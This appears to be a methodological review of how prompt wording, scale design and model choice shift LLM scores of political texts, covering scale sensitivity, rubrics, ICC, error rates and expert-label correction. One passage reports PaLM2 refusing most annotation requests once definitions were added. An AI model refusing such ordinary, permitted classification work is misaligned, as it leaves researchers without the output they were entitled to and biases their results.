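Changing only the numbers on the scale moves about one news sentence in seven between left, centre and right. Positions for whole parties have moved much less in the tests so far, although those tests would miss some kinds of movement. The most likely reason is that changes in the scores of single sentences partly cancel out when researchers average them, but the evidence for this is indirect.

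### Changing only the numbers

Researchers use different scales to place text from left to right. Nguyen and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5, Le Mens and Gallego from 0 to 100, and O'Hagan and Schein from −10 to +10. If a model placed each sentence at a fixed point between left and right, the choice of scale would hardly matter, because converting its score on one scale would give its score on another.

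In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested whether scores convert in this way. They asked five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B, to place 1,700 sentences on each of 16 scales. The sentences came from articles that eight US news outlets published in 2019 and 2020. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half allowed decimals, and the rest allowed only whole numbers. Half had negative numbers on the left and 0 in the middle, and the rest had no negative numbers, so an 11-point scale could run from −5 to +5 or from 0 to 10. Only the sentence describing the scale changed between prompts.

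Jo and colleagues then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these features. To make the scores comparable, they converted each one to a position between 0 and 1:

position = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The effect of a change of scale was measured in two ways. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a sentence's positions on the two scales. Semantic sensitivity is the share of sentences that change category. Positions below one third are "left", those above two thirds are "right", and the rest are "centre". The table shows three invented sentences on two of the scales.

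| Sentence | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 10 | Positions | Distance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.25 and 0.40 | 0.15 | Left, then centre |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.00 and 0.70 | 0.30 | Right both times |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | Centre both times |

Numerical sensitivity is 0.15, the average of the three distances. Semantic sensitivity is one third, because only one of the three sentences, A, changes category. Sentence B moves twice as far as A but stays in the same category, so a researcher who sorts texts into left, centre and right would not notice the move.

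In the real data, changing any one of the three features of the scale moved 13 to 15 per cent of the political sentences into a different category, and all five models were sensitive to each feature. Jo and colleagues ran the same test on film reviews, which the models rated from negative to positive, and on online comments, which they rated for toxicity. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the reviews changed category, compared with 29 to 40 per cent of the comments. Across all three kinds of text, scores moved by about a tenth of the scale on average.

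The toxicity results were worst when the scale included negative numbers. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, and the models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale continued down to −5. Left and right are opposites, so negative numbers suit them better. Negative numbers also affect people's answers. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and others, in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

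### How much of the movement is instability?

Some of the movement would occur even with a perfectly consistent model, because answers are rounded to the nearest point on the scale. Suppose a model always judges a sentence to be slightly left of centre, at 0.35 on a range from 0 (left) to 1 (right). If it must choose from three evenly spaced points, the nearest is 0.5, which counts as centre. If it must choose from five, the nearest is 0.25, which counts as left.

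This rounding can't explain all of the movement, because scores also moved on scales with decimals, where a model can give any position. When Jo and colleagues changed the number of points on those scales, scores moved by an average of 0.068, and 14.9 per cent of texts changed category. On whole-number scales, scores moved by an average of 0.128, and 21.5 per cent of texts changed category. These averages include the reviews and comments. Even with decimals available, the models often answered with whole numbers or the midpoint, a pattern that Licht and colleagues called heaping, so a scale from 1 to 3 may have been coarser in practice than the decimals allowed.

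Chance also affects the scores. Jo and colleagues ran the three open models at a temperature of 1, which the models' developers recommend or use themselves. At that setting, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. They do not report having any model score the same sentences twice on the same scale, so it is unclear how many of the 13 to 15 per cent would have changed category even with the scale unchanged. Repeating one of the 16 scales would provide a baseline.

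The figure could also be too low because the collection includes sentences about subjects other than politics. The prompt asked for the midpoint when a sentence gave no clear evidence of a leaning, so a sentence about a football match would probably receive the midpoint on every scale. If 40 per cent of the sentences always stayed at the midpoint for this reason, an overall figure of 14 per cent would mean that 23 per cent of the others changed category. A larger share might move in a manifesto, where most sentences are about policy.

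Letting the models reason for longer before answering helped only slightly. For the three open models, the average distance fell by 0.006 to 0.016, depending on which feature of the scale changed. But for Qwen3.8 27B, changing the number of points moved 22.0 per cent of texts to a different category, up from 19.1 per cent without the longer reasoning.

### A detailed rubric did not help

If scores move because "left" and "right" are vague, explaining the terms more fully should make the scores more stable. Jo and colleagues therefore repeated the whole test with a rubric, a table of the evidence that counts as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The rubric covered support for parties and politicians, economic policy, social and cultural values, policing and state power, and equality between groups. Some of the categories came from the Manifesto Project's codebook. The model scored the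 sentence on each subject and then overall, but Jo and colleagues analysed only the overall score.

The rubric barely changed how much the scores depended on the scale. Slightly more political sentences changed category with the rubric than without it. This suggests that the dependence arises when the model converts a judgement into a number, since clearer criteria for the judgement had so little effect.

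The rubric also lowered agreement with the dataset's labels. Jo and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Left, centre and right each get a score based on two things: the share of sentences the model put in that category that belonged there, and the share of sentences belonging there that the model found. Macro-F1 is the average of the three scores. Its average value was 0.56 with the basic prompt and 0.51 with the rubric, and it was lower with the rubric for every model and every scale.

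That is weak evidence that the rubric made the models worse at judging sentences. Each label describes the outlet that published the sentence, so a neutral sentence from a left-leaning outlet is labelled "left". A model that followed the rubric and called it neutral would be marked wrong. The result on steadiness is more reliable because it compares a model's scores only with one another.

### Small changes of wording

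Benoit and colleagues worried that trivial changes in a prompt might have large effects, so before their main analysis they tested nine versions of the instructions for scoring a manifesto summary. Each version combined one of three descriptions of the model's role, such as "You are a professor of economics", with one of three encouragements, such as "This will be fun!" All nine described the seven-point scale in the same way. They used each version to score 16 manifestos on six issues with three models, which produced 2,592 scores.

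Only 157 scores, or 6 per cent, differed from the score that most of the nine versions gave, nearly all by a single point. Benoit and colleagues concluded that small changes of wording were not critical for their purposes.

The wording of the encouragement might matter more to a researcher who needs one particular score. The 2,592 scores form 288 sets of nine, each for one manifesto, one issue and one model. The published counts divide the answers that differed from the majority of their set into those from sets where only one or two versions disagreed and those from sets that split 6–3 or 5–4. These counts imply that between a fifth and just over a third of the sets contained at least one disagreement. Changing the encouragement could therefore alter a fair number of individual scores, though rarely by more than a point.

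The test was also undemanding. None of the nine versions changed what the scale meant, and each score was for a summary of several hundred words, which gives a model more information than a single sentence.

Larger changes had clearer effects. In an early trial, Benoit and colleagues used the 11-point scales from an expert survey, which describe only the two ends. These gave consistently worse results than their own seven-point scales, which describe every point. On their tax and spending scale, for instance, a 3 means fairly high public spending with care to avoid excessive taxation, and a 5 means moderately low spending and somewhat lower taxes. They think the descriptions made the difference, although the scales also differed in their number of points.

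Their explanation fits the disappointing results for definitions and rubrics. A description of each point makes degree explicit, but the definitions that Nguyen and colleagues tested and the rubric of Jo and colleagues include little about it. A researcher could test the idea properly by keeping the number of points fixed and varying only the descriptions.

When Benoit and colleagues gave the models longer descriptions of each issue at the summary stage, the final scores tended to agree less well with the experts. They suspect that the models left out relevant passages that the longer descriptions did not mention. The order of the issues also mattered in an early version, which used one prompt to ask for a summary of all six. The last issue received a shorter summary that sometimes broke off. Asking about each issue separately solved this.

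### Does a model use the definition it receives?

Describing the policy area in the prompt has made little difference to the scores of whole manifestos. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Scaling Political Texts with ChatGPT*, an early version of their work on asking and averaging, had GPT-4 score long passages of the British manifestos with and without such a description. The table shows how closely the resulting positions correlated with those from a survey of experts.

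| Policy area | Manifestos | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 18 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Social | 18 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Immigration | 8 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

All three correlations fell slightly, but with so few manifestos the differences are too small to mean much. On social policy the correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.93 when Le Mens and Gallego used crowd workers' judgements as the benchmark instead. They concluded that GPT-4 already had a concept of each policy area similar to the one in the description.

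But GPT-4 may simply have ignored the description, which would produce the same scores as long as the description matched ordinary usage.

Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, explain why it matters whether a model uses the definition it is given. One well-known codebook of political events counts a labour strike as a protest, while an American project that records protests leaves strikes out. A model that relies on what it learned about the word "protest" in training will treat strikes the same way under both codebooks, so it will be wrong under one of them. Supplying the whole codebook doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

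Halterman and Keith therefore designed tests that researchers can run before they collect any human labels. They check whether the model answers only with categories from the codebook, whether it can match a definition to its category, and whether it correctly classifies the codebook's own examples. They also reverse or shuffle the order of the categories, which should not change the answers.

They applied their framework to codebooks on protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos. The manifesto codebook was the longest, with 142 categories and more than 5,000 tokens. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had difficulty following the codebooks. Training the models further on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 per cent.

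These models are similar in size to the Qwen model in the manifesto experiment, so Qwen may also have made little use of its definitions. The comparison is loose, because choosing among 142 categories is much harder than choosing a number from 1 to 5. The largest current models may follow codebooks better than these do.

Researchers can also neglect the definition. Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* (2026) that human coders ask questions when a category is unclear, which forces the researcher to settle what it means. A language model can return an answer for every text without flagging that the category is vague.

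### Party positions across thousands of runs

*Making Political Text Scaling Comparable* (Parschan, 2026) reports the most extensive test of party positions. Parschan used 17 methods, ranging from word counts to language models, to place manifestos, parliamentary speeches and tweets from Germany and the United States. Each method has settings that a researcher must choose, such as the model, the prompt or a list of keywords. Parschan attempted 5,537 runs with different combinations of settings, and 4,565 succeeded.

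To summarise how much the settings mattered, Parschan used the intraclass correlation, or ICC. For each method, the calculation splits a party's score into parts:

score = c + u + e

Here c is what the circumstances predict, such as the party, the country and the kind of text. The term u is a shift that one combination of settings gives to all the scores it produces, and e is whatever remains. The ICC is the share of the variation left after removing c that comes from these shared shifts:

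ICC = variance of u / (variance of u + variance of e)

An ICC of 1 means that all the remaining variation comes from shared shifts, and an ICC of 0 means that none of it does. The table shows the results for the three language-model methods most relevant to left-right prompts.

| Method | Successful runs | Combinations of settings | What varied | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and averaging | 192 | 24 | Seven settings, including the prompt | 0.09 |
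| Pairwise comparison | 126 | 14 | Two settings, including the prompt | 0.08 |
| Summarising, then scoring (Benoit and colleagues) | 37 | 6 | The model only | 0.02 |

Thirteen of the 17 methods had an ICC below 0.10, so the language models were not unusual in having low values. An ICC is a share of variance, which makes the shifts look smaller than they are. For asking and averaging, the ICC was 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, so the standard deviation of the shared shifts was about 30 per cent of the standard deviation of all the remaining variation.

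Parschan varied only the model for this method, so the figure of 0.02 is not evidence about prompts. The prompt stayed fixed partly because each run took about half an hour and partly because Benoit and colleagues had already found that wording mattered little. With only six combinations, the 95 per cent range for the ICC is 0.00 to 0.28. Benoit and colleagues' results give better reason to think that the choice of model matters little here. When they replaced all three of their commercial models with open ones, the new party positions correlated with the old ones at 0.92 to 0.96 on five issues. On decentralisation, where the manifestos hardly differ, the correlation was 0.78.

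### What the intraclass correlation misses

The ICC detects a change of settings only if the change moves the parties in the same direction. The invented example below starts with one prompt and shows three ways another prompt might change the results.

| Prompt | Left party | Centre party | Right party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| New prompt, shared shift | 50 | 60 | 70 |
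| New prompt, order reversed | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| New prompt, gaps halved | 45 | 50 | 55 |

The calculation removes the effect of the party by comparing each score with that party's average across the two prompts. With the shared shift, the original prompt puts every party 5 points below its average, and the new prompt puts it 5 points above. All the remaining variation comes from the prompts, so the ICC is 1.

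When the order reverses, the left party is 10 points below its average under the original prompt, the centre party is at its average and the right party is 10 points above. These differences add up to zero, as do the opposite differences under the new prompt. Neither prompt raises or lowers the parties' scores overall, so the ICC is 0 even though the left and right parties have changed places. Halving the gaps between the parties also gives an ICC of 0, for the same reason.

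Parschan acknowledges this limit and gives an example from latent semantic scaling, an older method in which the researcher chooses keywords for each end of the scale. Using the same manifestos, the method placed the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) on the far right when the keywords were the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when they came from another word list. Its ICC was only 0.19. A method based on topics had a higher ICC, 0.34, and changing the number of topics left the order of the German parties largely intact.

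A check by Parschan gives some idea of how often the language-model methods reversed the order. It tested whether each group of scores placed the German Greens to the left of the AfD, or the Democrats to the left of the Republicans. The order was always correct for pairwise comparison and for the method of Benoit and colleagues, but for asking and averaging it was wrong in 6.8 per cent of the groups where a comparison was possible. These reversals are real errors, because a prompt for asking and averaging names the two ends of the scale. A reversal means little for some older methods, which produce a scale without settling which end is left. Parschan does not report whether the errors came from particular prompts, particular models or texts with little political content. The check also covers only the parties furthest apart, and neighbouring parties could change places more easily.

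### Why sentences seem to move more than parties

Averaging offers a simple way to reconcile these results. As with a model's scoring errors, score changes that vary from sentence to sentence largely cancel out in a manifesto's average, but a change shared by all the sentences remains.

The stability of party positions therefore depends on how much of the movement is shared. Jo and colleagues' numerical sensitivity can't show this, because it counts equal moves to the left and right as the same distance.

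In another result, the models put between 44 and 67 per cent of the political sentences in the centre, depending on the scale. This suggests that movements into and out of the centre do not simply cancel, since the share would stay the same if they did. Rounding accounts for part of the difference, but the models evidently place more sentences in the middle on some scales than on others.

If a scale moves left-wing sentences to the right and right-wing sentences to the left, the gap between a left-wing party and a right-wing one shrinks, but the average for all the sentences may hardly change, as in the last row of the example above. The ICC would be 0, and the correlation with expert scores would stay high as long as all the gaps shrank by the same proportion. The party-level tests are therefore good evidence that the order of parties is fairly stable, but much weaker evidence about the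 distances between them.

The same limit applies to a test of labelled examples. Benoit and colleagues added three examples to each scoring prompt, one each from the left, centre and right of the issue, and compared the averages of nine scores with the expert surveys. The correlation was 0.87 on economic policy and 0.90 on social policy, with or without the examples. This suggests that the examples did not disturb the order of the parties, but the correlations would also have stayed the same if the examples had moved every party half a point to the right.

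Jo and colleagues showed that the scores of single sentences from American news move when the scale changes. The evidence that party positions are stable comes mostly from studies of manifestos, speeches and tweets that changed the prompt, model or other settings. Averaging may explain the difference, but this is an inference. Party positions might also look more stable because manifestos are clearer than news sentences, because changes of wording matter less than changes of scale, or because correlations and the ICC don't capture all of the movement.

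The Qwen experiment comes closest to showing both levels in the same texts, because the effect of a definition varied far more between sentences than the average effect suggests. But Nguyen and colleagues measured movement towards the expert labels, which does not show how far a manifesto would have moved left or right.

Existing data could test this directly. Le Mens and Gallego later scored each sentence of the British manifestos with and without the descriptions of economic and social policy, but they report only how well the manifesto averages matched the experts. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would show how far the descriptions moved each sentence's score. Averaging those shifts within each manifesto would then show how much of the movement cancels and whether the parties end up closer together.

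## Can a change of prompt change a political finding?

Changing the prompt can change a political finding. It affects a comparison between two parties when it moves their sentences by different amounts on the scale, so a small uneven shift can do harm where a larger but equal one may not.

Suppose party A's sentences average 2.5 on a five-point scale and party B's average 3.5, a gap of 1.0. If a researcher then adds a definition to the prompt and every score moves 0.3 points to the right, the averages become 2.8 and 3.8, and the gap is still 1.0.

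Now suppose the definition moves only the sentences about immigration, which make up 60 per cent of A's text and 20 per cent of B's. The new averages are

A: 2.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 2.68

B: 3.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.56

The gap between the two parties' averages has shrunk to 0.88. The model treated both parties' immigration sentences in the same way, but Party A writes about immigration more, so its average moved further.

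B is still clearly to the right of A. But a researcher who used the first prompt for one election and the second for the next would report that the parties had moved closer together, when only the prompt had changed.

Collecting more text does not remove a false difference created by the prompt, and it makes that difference more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose two parties have the same true average score, but the prompt creates a difference of 0.12 between their measured averages. If sentence scores have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 400 sentences per party, the standard error of the difference is √(1/400 + 1/400), or 0.07. The difference is then 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual standard. With 1,000 sentences per party, it is 2.7 standard errors, which is significant.

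### How often do conclusions change?

*Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) is the largest test of this problem. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion through the choice of model or prompt, by accident or on purpose. The researchers gave 18 models 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 199 prompts in all, five to seven per task. In two of the tasks, the models classified sentences from the British manifestos as left or right, on economic and on social policy.

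Baumann and colleagues used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with a model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

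| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 34% | 6% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. For Qwen2.5-7B, which is the size of model Nguyen and colleagues used in their experiment, the overall rate is (29.9 + 34.4 + 5.6) / 2, or 35 per cent.

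Random labels rarely create a false difference between two groups, but GPT-4o's labels did so in about a quarter of the cases where the human labels showed none. So its mistakes must often have affected one group more than the other, as in the immigration example. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41 per cent on average. Only 2.7 per cent of these estimates were within 10 per cent of the value from the human labels.

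The error rate was highest, at nearly 70 per cent, when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Error rates also varied by task, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some models on tasks such as judging the ideology of tweets. Larger and more accurate models made fewer errors, but on one task, some labels that scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

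On average, the style of the prompt seemed to matter very little. Whether it included labelled examples, and whether it was detailed or brief, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation that the researchers could explain, which was itself only 15 per cent of the total. This average can hide changes to individual conclusions, because those that a prompt corrects and those that it spoils cancel out. The analysis also held accuracy constant, so it hides any benefit that comes from a prompt making the labels more accurate.

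Someone who tried every combination of model and prompt but reported only one could support almost any claim. At least one combination produced a false difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and at least one missed the difference for 98 per cent of the hypotheses where the labels showed one. These figures are high partly because each task had 90 or more combinations and a single wrong result was enough for a hypothesis to count. With only the seven best models, they fell to about 70 and 68 per cent.

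### Are these error rates too high?

In a reply called *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that results vary widely with the choice of model and prompt, but questions how Baumann and colleagues counted errors. They treated the human labels as correct, although a good model may sometimes be more reliable than the original human labellers. They also generated about half the hypotheses automatically, for instance by comparing texts containing a certain word with texts that don't. Card expects that, with a good model and a sensible prompt, it would be much harder to hide a large, well-known difference, such as the one between Republicans and Democrats.

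The threshold for significance also inflates the count. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the evidence is nearly the same. The 31 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would misplace the Conservatives relative to Labour, but it is better evidence that small or borderline differences are unreliable.

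More recent work supports the doubt about human labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models label the same texts from the same instructions. Every model except one older, weaker one agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the humans.

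Baumann and colleagues found no link between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often the conclusions were wrong. But they had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which may have left too little disagreement for a link to show.

If ambiguous sentences cause much of the disagreement, some of the "wrong" conclusions may rest on defensible readings. Those conclusions are still a problem when comparing parties if one party writes more ambiguous sentences than the others. For example, a prompt that leads the model to read "more efficient" public services as a plan for cuts will shift the score of the party that uses the phrase most.

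Clearer instructions can help when a codebook leaves too much open. After Nakamura and colleagues clarified one, agreement rose both among the humans and between humans and models. How much instructions help seems to depend on how familiar the concept is. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used codebooks from experimental economics as prompts. Accuracy in recognising promises depended mostly on the choice of model, while the amount of detail mattered more for classifying strategic thinking, which the models had to learn from the instructions. Left and right are probably more like promises, which would explain why definitions have only small effects on left-right scores.

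The choice of model can also reverse a published political finding. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) re-examines a study by Rozenas and Stukal, who argued that Russian state television credits the country's leaders for good economic news and blames outside forces for bad news. When different language models labelled the same news fragments, their labels led to opposing conclusions about how the channel treated Russian officials.

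### Invalid answers and neutral answers

A prompt can also affect a finding by changing which texts receive a usable answer. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, measured this as compliance, the share of answers in the requested form. They varied whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether its wording was full or concise. This gave 16 prompts per task, or eight for the task that had no definitions. They used these prompts to have three older models judge whether comments were toxic, how positive film reviews were, how one tweet responded to another, and how headlines framed gun violence.

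Definitions raised the accuracy of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, from 53 to 68 per cent on the headlines and from 69 to 73 per cent on toxicity. They made almost no difference on the tweets.

Google's PaLM2 also rose in accuracy on the headlines, from 62 to 76 per cent, but these figures cover only valid answers. Its compliance fell from 40 per cent to less than 1 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer. In a political study, missing answers would distort a comparison between parties if the model skipped one party's sentences more often, or skipped mainly that party's most extreme ones.

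Asking for the probability of each label, instead of the label itself, usually reduced accuracy. This result does not apply directly to left-right scores, because a rating from 1 to 5 is a simpler request than a set of probabilities that must add up to 1.

Asking for an explanation had a more worrying effect. It raised the share of film reviews that ChatGPT called neutral from 20 to 54 per cent, while human readers had called about 18 per cent neutral. A similar shift towards the midpoint in political sentences would shrink the measured gap between left-wing and right-wing parties.

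The published version of the study, *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), adds GPT-4o and again reports that small changes to the prompt, such as asking for an explanation, can greatly alter how often each label appears.

### Measuring prompt stability

Researchers can check how much their labels depend on the wording before they pay for any expert labels. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, adapted a method for checking whether human coders agree. It works as follows:

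1. The researcher writes a prompt and picks a sample of texts. Barrie and colleagues used up to 500.
2. The model labels the same texts with the same prompt many times, 30 in their tests. Each run counts as a separate coder, and the agreement between runs is the stability within a prompt.
3. A separate program rewords the prompt, and the model labels the texts once with each version. Each version now counts as a coder, and their agreement is the stability between prompts.
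4. The program produces further sets of rewordings that stray more and more from the original, to find out when agreement breaks down.

The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose a model labels four sentences left, left, right, right under one prompt and left, right, right, right under another. The labels differ for one sentence in four, so observed disagreement is 0.25. Three of the eight labels are left and five are right, so two drawn at random would differ with a probability of 0.54. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.54, or about 0.53, even though three quarters of the sentences get the same label under both prompts. Barrie and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores.

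In some of the tests, GPT-3.5 classified the British manifestos as left or right on economic policy and also scored them from 1 to 10. The ten-point scores were highly stable when the same prompt ran repeatedly. On the left-or-right task, a small DeepSeek model was less stable than GPT-4o, and the agreement between its labels fell much faster as the wording changed. All the main tests, with about 3.1 million labels, cost roughly $158 in total, and 2 per cent of the data was enough to show the basic pattern for most tasks.

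Barrie and colleagues stress that a high alpha does not mean the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake under every wording. A comparison between parties can also change with the prompt even when alpha is high. In the immigration example, if both parties have equally many sentences, 40 per cent of all sentences move by 0.3 points. The average squared difference between the two prompts' scores is then 0.4 × 0.3², or 0.036. If the scores have an overall standard deviation of about 1, the average squared difference expected by chance is about 2, so alpha is 1 − 0.036/2, or about 0.98. The prompts look almost perfectly interchangeable, but one of them makes the gap between the parties 12 per cent smaller.

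### Correcting an estimate with expert labels

A random sample of expert labels can remove this kind of error from an average. Egami, Hinck and colleagues developed a method for doing so, called design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In a simple form, each sentence receives the score

corrected score = predicted score + (R / π) × (expert score − predicted score)

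R is 1 if an expert scored the sentence and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the sentence was chosen for expert scoring. In the simplest case, the predicted score is the language model's own score. Egami and colleagues usually improve this prediction by training a second program to predict the expert label from the model's label and other facts about the text. They never use a text's own expert label when making the prediction for that text.

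Suppose each party has 10,000 sentences and experts score a random 100 of them, so π is 0.01. If the model gives one of these sentences a 3 and the expert gives it a 2, the corrected score is 3 + 100 × (2 − 3), or −97. That score is meaningless for a single sentence, but each expert-scored sentence represents 100 sentences, so the average correction across all 10,000 equals the average difference between expert and model in the sample. If the experts score party A's sampled sentences 0.18 lower than the model on average, the party's average falls from 2.68 to 2.50. If they score party B's 0.06 lower, its average returns from 3.56 to 3.50, and the gap is 1.0 again.

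A real sample will not match these differences exactly. If expert and model scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.8, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.11, nearly as large as the distortion of 0.12. Reducing the standard error to 0.04 would take about 800 expert labels per party. The correction therefore removes the bias on average, but with a small sample the result is too imprecise to establish a small difference between parties.

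The method works even if the model's errors are large and favour one party. The researcher only has to choose the sentences for expert labelling at random, with known probabilities that are all above zero. Ignoring the errors can give misleading results even when most labels are correct. In a simulation with 90 per cent accuracy, a 95 per cent confidence interval, which should include the true value 95 times in 100, did so only 40 times. With 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals included the true value close to 95 times in 100 on the real datasets that Egami and colleagues report in detail.

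In less encouraging tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections of this kind reduced false differences, but missed differences rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. Part of that increase arises because the correction accounts for uncertainty that the uncorrected analysis understates. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20 per cent. Card finds this puzzling, because in theory the correction should tend to do better, and wonders whether a few cases distort the average. He also cites a parallel study by Yang, Xu and others, in which the correction usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels to be worthwhile.

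The correction cannot remove the experts' errors. If experts place one party's sentences too far to the right because they recognise the party, the corrected average will be too far to the right too. Models may have the same bias when a prompt names the party.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a partial remedy. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and a more senior judge labels a random part of it. The judge's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In experiments with simulated and partly simulated data, this reduced the error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the judge's labels alone, provided the coders' labels contained useful information. The judge's labels are still the final standard, so if the judge defined "left" wrongly, that mistake would carry into the result.

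### Checks for a study of party positions

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their hypotheses, models and prompts before scoring any sentences, and report the results of every combination they try. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah propose a stricter rule in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), under which researchers commit to an analysis that will use the next model to be released. Because that model has not been released when they commit, they cannot tune the prompt to get the result they want from it.

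A stability test on only a few hundred sentences can then identify prompts whose scores change when they are reworded. Alpha can stay high even when the gap between the parties changes, so the researcher should also calculate that gap under each prompt, along with each party's share of valid answers and of midpoint scores.

Experts should score a random sample of sentences from every party, so that the model's scores can be compared with theirs. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises checking the errors for each category separately, and how far they distort the final estimate. Average accuracy is not enough, because a model that moves a tenth of left-wing sentences to the centre but makes no mistakes on right-wing ones may be over 90 per cent accurate, yet nearly all its errors will affect the left-wing party. Breaking the errors down by topic would expose a problem like the one with immigration.

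Nakamura and colleagues suggest that human readers review sentences on which several models disagree and use them to improve the codebook. These sentences are unusually difficult, so treating them as a random sample would understate the model's accuracy and bias the correction. Researchers can still include extra difficult sentences in the expert sample if they set each sentence's probability of selection in advance and use that probability as π.

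If the gap lies between 0.88 and 1.0 under every reasonable prompt, and the expert sample agrees, the researcher can safely report that party B is to the right of party A. To claim that the gap narrowed by 0.05 between two elections, the researcher would need to use the same prompt and model for both, and have enough expert labels from each election to show that the model's errors had not changed.

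## Does the scoring model's own politics colour its scores?

A scoring model's politics could affect its scores, but researchers have not shown that left-leaning models generally place texts too far left or too far right. There is stronger evidence that models can score the same statement differently when the prompt names a party, and that many models put too many texts in the centre. Both errors can change the measured distance between parties.

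### The parts of a score

Adding the prompt to the earlier formula for a model's score gives four parts:

s = t + p + m + e

As before, t is the score that experts would give the sentence and e is the error specific to that sentence. The prompt shift, p, is zero under the basic prompt. The scoring model's directional error, m, is its tendency to score too far left or right.

A researcher can't separate the prompt's effect, p, from the model's error, m, using a single score. Running the same model with different prompts gives an estimate of p. Comparing models on the same prompt shows how their errors differ, but measuring m for any one model requires expert labels.

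As with a change of prompt, the damage depends on whether m is the same for every text. In this invented example, experts place a left-wing party at 2 and a right-wing party at 4 on the five-point scale.

| Scoring model's error | Left party | Right party | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Every text 0.5 too far left | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Only the right party's texts 0.5 too far right | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | +0.25 |
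| Every text pulled halfway to the centre | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The uniform error has the largest average but does not affect the comparison. Pulling texts to the centre halves the gap, even though the errors average zero.

A model's political lean need not cause any of these errors. A model whose own answers favour policies at 2 on the scale can still score texts at 2, 3 and 4 correctly. Many models do lean left of centre in their own answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), for example, found 66 models clustered on the centre-left of a Swiss voting questionnaire.

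If a model's political lean does distort its scores, the direction is hard to predict. A left-leaning model might read left-wing policies into ambiguous sentences and score them too far left. Or it might treat its own position as the centre and score moderate texts too far right. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama 3.1 as having a left-wing bias in this second sense, because its ratings of news articles tended to be further right than the reference labels.

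One small test suggests that models with different political leans can make similar errors. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models as judges, which earlier trials had placed at the left, middle and right of the models tested. Each judge scored a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced text on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively. The three scores for the balanced text had a standard deviation of only 1.59, so the judges' own leans seem to have made little difference to it. However, the test used only one balanced text, which may itself have been slightly left-wing, in which case a positive score was not necessarily an error.

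In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score whole manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election on environmental protection and climate change. For the 25 parties that could be compared with an expert survey, the models ranked the parties in largely the same order as the experts but placed them systematically closer to the green end. Corti and Siraj attribute the gap to the difference between what parties promise and what they do in government.

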